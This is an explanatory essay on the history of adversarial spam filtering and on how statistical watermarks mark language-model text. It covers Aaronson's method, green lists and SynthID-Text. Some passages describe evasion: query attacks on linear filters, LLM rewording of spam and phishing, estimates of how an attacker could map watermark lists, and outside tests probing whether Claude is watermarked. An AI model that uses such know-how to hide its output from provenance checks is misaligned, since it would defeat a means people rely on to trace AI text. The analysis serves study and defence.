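Retraining responds to attacks that have already happened. In their 2004 model, Dalvi and colleagues instead had the filter anticipate the spammer's best reply. The filter first learns from unaltered mail. For each message x′ that might arrive, it then works out which original spams a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

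P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum covers every spam x that the spammer would send as x′. A message containing "sexy", "sex" and five innocent words may be very rare in past spam. But if it is the cheapest disguise for the two-word message, the filter treats it as at least as likely to occur in spam as the two-word message was.

In the model, each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the original filter completely, finds the best disguise, and does not know about the adjustment. Lowd and Meek considered these assumptions unrealistic. A spammer who learned of the adjustment could look for a different disguise, and one who chose words badly might not send the messages that the filter was adjusted to catch.

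In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade a filter. Their attacker has a spam to send and a legitimate message, and can submit any message to see how the filter classifies it. The attacker knows that the filter is linear, meaning that it adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold, but does not know the weights. A naive Bayes filter is linear if it adds the logarithms of the odds instead of multiplying the odds.

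If every added or removed word counts equally, an attacker can get a message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with any version of the message that passes, then repeatedly tries to undo one change or replace two changes with one, keeping the result if it still passes, until no such improvement remains. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of possible words, so the search is feasible even with a large vocabulary. The guarantee assumes that the filter does not change during the search and that its owner neither limits nor detects the queries.

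In Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the email provider moves first by committing to a filter, and the spammer observes it and chooses the best reply. The provider therefore picks the filter that will do best after that reply, even if another would do better on today's mail. This removes the assumption that the spammer is responding to an outdated filter, but the provider needs a good estimate of what the spammer stands to gain or lose, and the spammer must reply rationally. The spammer's gain need not equal the provider's loss, which suits email because spammers care about sales, not the provider's error rate as such.

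All three models omit the long series of retraining and new attacks that providers faced. They also treat the adversary as a single decision-maker, whereas real spam came from many people using a mix of older and newer tools.

### How filters fared against real spam

Opinions from the time are weak evidence of how much these attacks mattered, and archives of real spam are better. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said added words could fool Bayesian filters, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian product said the words had little effect.

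Calton Pu and Steve Webb published a study of such an archive in 2006. They tracked spammers' techniques over time using tests from SpamAssassin, each of which looks for a particular sign of spam. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that 236 of the 495 tests (48%) tracked techniques that died out, 64 (13%) tracked techniques that persisted, and the rest showed mixed or fluctuating patterns. When Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spams from 2003 to 2007, 51% died out and 31% persisted. Pu and Webb had not published their definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, and the difference in persistence may not mean much.

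Filters may have driven some of these techniques out. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, compared changes in each technique's use with the date SpamAssassin began to detect it. Disguising text with formatting code had peaked in 2003 and declined further after SpamAssassin added tests for it in 2004. But illegal characters in subject lines rose from about 1% of spam to 5% after a 2003 release could detect them. SpamAssassin often needs more than one sign of spam to block a message, so spammers could sometimes keep using a technique that filters recognised.

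Guerra and colleagues also ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For more than 65% of the messages from 2006, the January 2007 release matched more signs of spam than any other release. That share fell below 30% for messages from 2007. This suggests that spammers changed their methods within about a year, although a release could match fewer signs than another and still catch the message.

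The same experiment gives a rough idea of what happens to a filter that nobody updates. Guerra and colleagues sorted the spam into four groups by which releases caught it. Combined, their figures for the groups imply that the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of evasion, because the 2009 developers had seen most of the archive's spam before writing their rules, and the experiment left out blocklists and other checks that the older release relied on. SpamAssassin's tests are also largely hand-written, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about a learned word filter that is no longer retrained.

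Some signs of spam lasted much longer. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) tracked a public rule that checked for a particular format in the markers separating the parts of a message. The rule matched 17.5% of spam collected between January 2004 and May 2005, and no legitimate mail. Spammers could have read the rule and changed their software, but many evidently had not. In a 2004 study cited by Guerra and colleagues, Terry Sullivan called rapid change in spam a myth after finding that most of the variation among 2,500 spam messages did not depend on when they arrived.

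Learned filters held up well when they kept training. At the TREC trials, where filters learned as they processed a stream of mail, they did about as well on newer email as on older email. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

The claim that evasion quickly outpaced filters that nobody updated is broadly right, but the speed depended on the attacker. An attacker with access to the filter could beat it after a few thousand test messages, whereas spammers as a whole took months or years to abandon a technique, and some never did. For filters that kept learning, the larger failures mostly occurred in laboratory attacks that few spammers used.

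### Tests on recent classifiers

Newer spam filters can also fail badly if they are not retrained. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained five neural networks from scratch and adapted a sixth, DistilBERT, which had already been trained on a large body of general text. All six were at least 97% accurate on unaltered mail from the Enron collection. When the researchers replaced the most telling words with ones unknown to the filter, accuracy fell to between 55% and 89%. Spammers would find this attack hard to use because it removes words the message may need. Replacing words with synonyms preserved more of the meaning but left accuracy between 94% and 97%, partly because many of the chosen words had no available synonym.

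Hotoğlu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 ordinary emails. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, while the other five filters classified only 32% to 46% correctly, worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 had no instructions to evade a filter, and the filters were trained on Enron-era mail. The results are therefore better evidence of how the filters handle unfamiliar text than of how they handle deliberate evasion, and retraining on newer mail might have corrected many of the errors.

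Large language models have done better as spam filters for text messages. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), GPT-4 classified 98.7% of messages correctly without special training, and between 98.7% and 99.7% after attacks on the wording.

Language models can now also do the rewriting that Graham thought would take AI. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested filters on fraudulent emails reworded by language models. The share caught by naive Bayes and another traditional classifier fell to as low as 87%, and giving the models examples of good rewrites lowered detection rates further. Gmail's filter also caught fewer of the reworded emails. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites these results as evidence that traditional filters fail against such rewriting. That overstates a fall to 87%, though at a large provider a drop of even a few percentage points would let through many more fraudulent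 emails.

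## How email filtering came to rely on more than wording, 2004–2026

Retraining content filters helped little when spammers put the pitch in an image or wrote it in bland language, so email providers added checks that did not depend on the text. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On different days in the autumn of 2008, these checks rejected between 32% and 56% of the spam before it reached the content filter.

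### Evidence about the sender

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let a receiving server check that address. All three use the domain name system (DNS), a public directory where the owner of a domain such as example.com can publish information about it.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine contacting it is on the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a private key. The receiver fetches the matching public key from DNS and uses it to check that the signed parts have not changed.

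SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the reader never sees. A fraudster can write a bank's address in the "From" line, send the message from fraud.example, and pass SPF for fraud.example. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the owner of the "From" domain ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

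Authentication identifies the domain responsible for a message, but spammers can register domains and authenticate their own mail. Authentication helps against spam mainly by making reputation more reliable. A provider can record how a domain or server has behaved and use that record to decide how to treat its next message, regardless of the wording.

Blocklists are the simplest form of reputation. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) tracked one that held 4 to 6 million machine addresses at any time, all of which had sent mail to decoy accounts. Most of the domains they studied accepted less mail from a machine after that machine was listed, although filters that had learned to recognise the spam may account for part of the drop. Spammers responded by sending through botnets (networks of hijacked computers), because many of those computers had no bad record yet.

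### User reports and shared signatures

When someone clicks "report spam", the provider gets a labelled example. Graham had doubted that ordinary users would sort their mail, but a large provider needs only a few to do so. Suppose a campaign targets a million accounts and one recipient in a thousand reports it. After the first 50,000 deliveries, the provider has about 50 reports and can still block the other 950,000 copies. It can also protect every user at once by retraining one central filter.

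A spammer can open an account to test messages against a central filter, but frequent updates shorten the time the results stay useful. A constant supply of user reports also makes filters more likely to retrain faster than spammers find new words, as Lowd and Meek had hoped. The reports are imperfect labels, because people make mistakes and spammers can open accounts to mark their own mail as legitimate.

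Providers also share signatures of known spam. A signature is a short fingerprint computed from a message, and any server that has it can reject a matching message without analyzing its wording. An exact signature stops matching if one character changes, so practical systems tolerate small differences or match a part the spammer needs to keep, such as the link.

Kanich and colleagues report that content filters pushed spammers to make every message different. The operators of Storm, a large botnet, sent each hijacked computer a template and lists of interchangeable subject lines, names and links, which it combined into a unique message for each recipient. Links were harder to vary, and in *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues counted 11.9 million web addresses in spam from the Grum botnet, on only 348 domains. Another botnet, Rustock, filled its spam with millions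 of meaningless domains to poison domain blocklists. Spammers did use poisoning in practice, then, but against these blocklists rather than the word counts that researchers had attacked.

### What a spam message earned

Kanich and colleagues measured spammers' income by infiltrating the Storm botnet. In March and April 2008, they changed the links in some of its spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy returned an error at checkout, so the "sales" they counted were attempts to buy.

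Receiving servers accepted about 23.8% of 347.6 million pharmacy messages. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales totaling $2,731.88, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages sent.

The researchers also had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly permissive setting, let through about one in 760. Hotmail rejected most of the messages at the server, while Gmail accepted many and filed them as junk. These results cover one botnet's campaigns over a few weeks, and Kanich and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services.

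The income was small compared with the cost of sending. A pharmacy typically paid the spammer about half of each sale, so the campaign earned

0.5 × $2,731.88 / 347.6 ≈ $3.93 per million messages.

Hiring others to send the spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages, about 20 times as much. Because Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably advertising for themselves and paying only to build and maintain the botnet. They estimated that the whole network's pharmacy spam could bring in about $3.5 million a year before the split.

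In Dalvi and colleagues' model, this income limits how much a spammer can afford to spend on disguising each message. The limit is about 0.0004 cents for an average Storm pharmacy message. Even an imperfect filter could therefore hurt the business. If sending had cost $3 per million messages, blocking a quarter of the messages that reached inboxes would have turned a profit into a loss.

Filtering also encouraged spammers to send more messages to make up for those that were blocked. Kanich and colleagues wrote in 2008 that years of adaptation on both sides had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the spam problem. Mail servers still had to handle an estimated 120 billion spam messages a day, even if users of a good filter saw few of them.

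### Shutting down hosts and payment accounts

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after a *Washington Post* investigation. McColo housed the computers that controlled six major botnets. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, and the botnets resumed sending spam until that company cut it off too.

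Reports of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some organisations counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Clayton's figures show that the botnets had been sending the spam that was easiest to reject without reading it, which these counts tended to leave out. Some of the British provider's customers had a check that rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. It had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam.

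According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), spam volumes began rising again after two weeks and returned to their earlier level within about four months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some reduction in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but also reported that total volume recovered.

Levchenko and colleagues looked for something spammers would find harder to replace than a hosting company. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and made over 100 purchases to trace who handled the money. New domains could cost less than $1 each, and criminals sold access to a thousand hijacked computers for $5 to $200. But three banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study. Opening a new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took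 days or weeks.

Card networks and brand owners began acting on this weakness in 2011. Brand owners made undercover purchases, identified the seller's account and complained to the card network, which could fine the seller's bank. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues made their own purchases over two years to see what happened after a seller stopped using an account.

| Next attempted purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
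|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints hurt sellers of counterfeit software most, because opponents pursued every new account these sellers opened. In November 2011, one program told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a forum user soon wrote that all such programs had closed. A pharmacy advertiser complained in March 2012 that Visa "is burning us with napalm", but pharmacies usually found another bank. A forced move could still cost them more than $1 million in funds that the old bank had held back.

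Pharmacies also adapted to the pressure on payments by screening out undercover buyers. Some telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents, but this put off real customers as well. An advertiser for one such pharmacy said only about 10% of his orders were now going through. By the time McCoy and colleagues finished their study in 2012, the pressure on payments had already outlasted the effect of closing McColo.

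### Gmail's filter and the rules for bulk senders

Large providers have continued to improve how their filters process text. In November 2023, Google (2023) described RETVec, a component of Gmail's spam filter that turns text into numbers for a classifier. It works from the characters in a word and is trained to resist misspellings, invisible characters and lookalike letters. This helps with disguised words, a problem that retraining on word counts had only partly solved.

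Google reports that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%, but gives no absolute rates. If the 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old text classifier caught at most 72% of the spam in the comparison. Google claims that Gmail as a whole catches over 99.9% of spam, so either the comparison used unusually difficult spam or Gmail depends heavily on its other checks.

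Google and Yahoo then tightened their requirements for senders. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), published in October 2023, announced rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024, these senders had to authenticate their mail, make unsubscribing easy and keep complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. Google also tells senders to keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

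Google enforced the rules in stages. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of noncompliant mail, then began gradually rejecting such mail in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. In November 2025, Google tightened enforcement again, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. The figures show that senders complied, but they do not measure spam, since a spammer who starts authenticating also reduces the count.

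Google currently claims, in *Email that keeps your private information safe*, that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, close to Kumaran's 2023 figure. If Gmail stops exactly 99.9% of spam, about 14 million unwanted messages a day still reach inboxes.

Google's 99.9% figure comes from the company itself and can include only spam that somebody has identified. The Storm experiment is outside evidence that Gmail could perform this well, but it tested mass advertising in 2008. Google gives no absolute false positive rate with its claim, so outsiders cannot tell how much legitimate mail Gmail users lose.

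### Spam written by AI

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam in their data by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. According to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, the researchers used spam from before ChatGPT, which was almost certainly written by humans, as a baseline for recognising AI text in later messages. The estimate still depends on a classifier to tell AI text from human text.

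The study cannot show whether AI-written spam gets through more often, because its data consisted of spam that had been detected, as Greenberg notes in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that better grammar and a more formal style "likely" help messages evade filters, but this is an inference. The researchers found spammers using AI to produce several versions of the same message. But Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve their writing and had not changed their strategies.

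Filters that rely on text remain vulnerable in laboratory tests. SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had reworded, but at most 0.4% of spam altered by simple word replacement. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested a good-word attack, which adds chosen words or sentences to an email, on classifiers built from the language models GPT-2 and BERT. The classifiers missed all the spam when the text was added at the very start of the email. The attack was generally weaker when the text was added further down, where it would be more practical for spammers.

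Rewording the spam in the SpamAssassin test cost 0.17 cents per email, about 430 times what an average Storm pharmacy message earned its sender. A spammer can spread the cost by sending each version to many people, but filters can then recognise the copies more easily by signature. The cost will deter spammers less as language models get cheaper, though they will still need links and servers that providers have not blocked.

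### Lost mail, small senders and targeted fraud

Checks on the sender can also block legitimate mail. Some customers of Clayton's British provider had settings that refused all mail to an address under heavy attack, including legitimate mail. A forwarded message can fail SPF because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list. A mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate a DKIM signature. Google exempts forwarded and mailing list messages from its DMARC matching requirement, but other providers may still reject them if the domain owner's policy is strict.

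The bulk-sender rules mostly don't apply to people who send little mail, but a small organisation can fall under them through one large mailing. Google permanently classes a sender as bulk once it sends close to 5,000 messages in a single day. On a mailing of that size, 5 complaints reach the 0.1% limit and 15 reach 0.3%. In a survey by Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 requirements. This suggests that some were unprepared, but does not show how much of their mail was rejected.

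Targeted phishing is a more serious gap. A fraudster who writes to one employee generates few reports and no bulk copies for filters to match, and may send from a hijacked account that passes every authentication test. One success can be worth far more than a pharmacy order, so the fraudster can afford to spend more on each message.

Language models make this work easier. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* used web searches to research each person and had a model write a tailored email. The tailored emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so the personal details mattered more than AI authorship. Research at Brigham Young University found people more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones, according to KSL's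 *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. Both studies concern how people respond to messages they see, so they do not show that filters miss more of them.

### What the defence had to work with

Email providers had five advantages against mass spam, most of which are weaker against targeted fraud:

1. Users supplied fresh labels at almost no cost, provided that enough of them received similar messages and recognised them as spam.
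2. A provider could update one filter for everyone while a campaign was still under way.
3. Every message had to pass through the recipient's provider, which could delay it, reject it or put it in a junk folder, and could require senders to follow rules.
4. Servers, domains and links gave evidence that a spammer could not change by rewording the message, though replacements were often cheap.
5. Mass spammers earned so little per message that small increases in cost or losses in delivery could make a campaign unprofitable.

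## How statistical watermarks mark a model's text, 2022–2024

A spam filter can only use the evidence a sender leaves in a message, but the provider of a language model can add evidence to the text because its own software generates it. Scott Aaronson at OpenAI, a team at the University of Maryland, and Google DeepMind published influential ways of doing this between 2022 and 2024. All three methods add the watermark as the model picks each token.

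### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT models in 2022. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the day's weather cold and then adds a second adjective. "Overcast" and "grey" both fit, and readers will rarely care which one appears, while "sugary" would be a very odd choice. Normally a random number determines which word the model picks. A watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. The calculation uses a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but whose outputs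 look random to anyone without the key.

Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could recognise its digits in a record of the moves. Similarly, someone with the key can recalculate the number behind each token choice and check whether the text follows those numbers more closely than expected by chance. The numbers depend on the preceding tokens, so the key may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next.

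### Aaronson's keyed choice

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, described his proposal in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. When several tokens are equally likely, the software simply picks the one to which the keyed function gives the highest number. He explained the general rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). For each token i, the model supplies a probability pᵢ and the keyed function supplies a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the highest value of

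rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

The exponent puts unlikely tokens at a disadvantage. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and their keyed numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "grey". If both keyed numbers had been 0.5, it would have written "overcast".

To someone without the key, each token still appears with its original probability. If r is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) is below x is x^p. The probability density for "grey" at x is therefore 0.4x^(−0.6), and the chance that "overcast" scores below x is x^0.6. Their product is 0.4 for every x, so "grey" is chosen 40% of the time, as in an ordinary random draw.

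The detector needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. It recalculates r for each token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average. Watermarked tokens tend to have higher values of r. If the model had two equally likely options, the software chose the one with the larger of two random numbers, which raises the average to 1.5. With four equally likely options, the average is about 2.08. If only one token was possible, the average stays at 1 and the token provides no evidence.

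Aaronson's prototype calculated r from strings of five tokens. Shorter strings recur more often, so the watermark would keep favouring the same combinations of words and become easier to notice. Longer strings make the watermark more fragile, because changing one word alters every string that contains it. If an editor is likely to change one word in every K, Aaronson recommends strings shorter than K.

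The OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built the prototype, which seemed to need a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it. According to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, one concern was that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. The company first announced a text watermark in October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

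### Green lists and the z-test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes the model's probabilities. Before generating each token, the software uses the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token as usual. In the private version, a secret key also helps determine the lists, so outsiders cannot reconstruct them.

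Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 60% to 92%. If the colours are the other way round, it falls to 17%. The boost has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A red token with a probability of 99.9% falls only to about 99.3%, even if every alternative is green. A simpler "hard" version bans red tokens altogether, which could prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

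To test a text, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, it calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance would produce 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If 70% of the tokens are green, G is 140 and z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unwatermarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. A text of this length needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed it.

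They tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, written by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With a boost of δ = 2, the passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. With δ = 1, it caught only 76.7%. A stronger boost makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the text more.

The false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is calculated from the mathematics of randomly chosen lists, and a few hundred passages are too few to confirm it. Graham had to estimate his spam filter's false positive rate from real mail, but a designer can calculate a watermark's rate in advance because the lists are random whatever the writer's subject or style.

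Repetition can distort the calculation. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains another green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated combination only once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2024, turns the choice of each token into a knockout tournament:

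1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a fresh set of scores for each round.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. A tournament of m rounds has 2^m candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
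5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates for every token. A practical version can calculate how each round changes the probabilities without drawing them all. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token.

One round shows how the watermark works. Suppose "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0. "Grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so "overcast" wins 84% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. If the scores are equal, both 0 or both 1, the probability of "overcast" stays at 60%. The four combinations are equally likely, so "overcast" wins exactly 60% of the time on average.

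The detector recalculates the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the one-round example, the winning token's average score is 0.62. Further rounds add evidence, but each narrows the choice of tokens for the next, so later rounds add less.

In Google's tests, SynthID-Text detected a larger share of its watermarked texts than Aaronson's method did of its own, at the same text length and a 1% false positive rate. The advantage was largest when the model had little freedom in choosing words. SynthID-Text can also leave doubtful texts unclassified, much as SpamBayes sorted some mail into "unsure".

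### Does the watermark change the writing?

Green lists change the model's average behaviour. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average probability of "overcast" over all possible lists falls from 60% to about 57%, because the boost brings the two options' average probabilities closer together. The effect disappears when the model is certain of the next token or when all tokens are equally likely, and is greatest in between. *BiMark* (2025) adapts green lists to remove this bias, using a coin flip to decide which list to favour.

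Aaronson's method and the standard form of SynthID-Text preserve each token's probability on average over the keyed numbers. But with a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. If a phrase recurs within a response, the watermark pushes the next word in the same direction each time, which can trap the model in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by turning the watermark off for the next token whenever the last four tokens have already served as context in that response. On average over possible keys, a whole response is then as likely as it would be without a watermark.

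That guarantee covers one response at a time. Several watermarked answers to the same question tend to resemble each other more than unmarked answers do. The software could also store contexts from earlier responses, but this would require more computation and make the watermark harder to detect. Under Aaronson's rule, the same prompt would always produce the same answer, so he suggested mixing in some ordinary random choices. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but removes the guarantee.

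Google tested the standard form on live traffic in its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

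These results are good evidence that users do not notice the watermark in individual answers. Each user rated only the responses they saw, so the ratings do not show whether answers to different users became more alike. The live test also measured only quality, not how reliably Google can detect the watermark in real Gemini text.

### Length and freedom of choice

Each token provides only weak evidence, so the detector needs many of them. If 70% of a text's tokens are green and γ is 0.5, z is only 2.8 for 50 tokens. It reaches 4 at 100 tokens and 5.7 at 200. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024), the Maryland team gives a formula for the length required:

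T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²),

where ε is how far the number of green tokens exceeds the chance level, as a proportion of that level. A text that is 70% green has 40% more green tokens than expected, so ε is 0.4 and the detector needs 100 tokens to reach a z of 4. If only 55% are green, ε is 0.1 and it needs 1,600. Rewriting a text usually lowers the share of green tokens, and so sharply increases the length needed.

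The evidence in each token depends on how much choice the model had. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is zero when only one token is possible and rises as the probabilities spread over more options. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens his method needs grows in proportion to

(1/H²) × log(1/α),

where H is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy makes the necessary text four times as long, while reducing the acceptable error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Freedom of choice therefore limits a watermark more than the demand for certainty does.

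Some kinds of text leave little choice of words. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% as the next word. A list of the first 200 prime numbers offers almost no choice beyond its formatting. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, points out that only "Mathematica" correctly follows "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and only "4" correctly completes "2 + 2 =". Computer code must also be exact in many places, so most of its watermark signal may lie in the comments and in arbitrary names.

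The failures in the Maryland trial fit this explanation. A watermarked passage about the Bee Gees had a z-score of 12.73. A sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format scored 2.40, and another, in which the model reproduced a human-written article almost word for word, scored −1.13. When the team excluded the quarter of passages with the least entropy, the detector caught all the rest.

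Light proofreading leaves little signal for a different reason. If a student asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, the model chooses only the few words it changes. The detector will probably miss them, which is arguably right, since the student wrote nearly everything. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because the model chooses every word, even if a person supplied all the ideas. A positive result is therefore evidence that a model chose the words, but a teacher or editor may also want to know who supplied the ideas.

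Progress in AI may make watermarks harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, meaning that the next token is more predictable, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. Users can change it too, through settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark when users change such settings from their defaults.

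### Writing the signal and keeping a secret

A watermark can work even when its method is public. Google released the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024), and each provider can use the same method with its own secret key. A spam filter's equivalent secret was its table of word probabilities, which Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker could exploit after a few thousand test messages.

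Words have no such fixed value under a watermark. By Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula, an attacker would have to submit about 2.5 billion tokens to the detector to map every list if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each list depends on one preceding token. With four preceding tokens, the number rises to about 3 × 10²³. When each list depends on only one token, an attacker could learn some of the lists with much less work. Using more preceding tokens makes the lists harder to learn but, as with Aaronson's strings, each edit then does more damage to the watermark.

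Even detecting whether a model has a watermark can be difficult without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude. The test asks the model to copy a number and then choose one of four words, such as fruits, to see whether changing the number shifts the choice. It detected no watermark in ten initial set-ups, although Anthropic had announced that the model carried one. Experiments on an open model showed one possible reason. If the software also switches off the watermark for contexts that appear in the prompt, copying the number disables the watermark for the choice being tested.

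A redesigned test found a shift in Claude's choices, but Desyatirikov judged the result inconclusive because the model had refused to answer some versions of the prompt more often than others. A related Claude model later showed a shift of the same size after Anthropic began watermarking it, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Outsiders may therefore detect that a watermark exists, but this would not give them the key.

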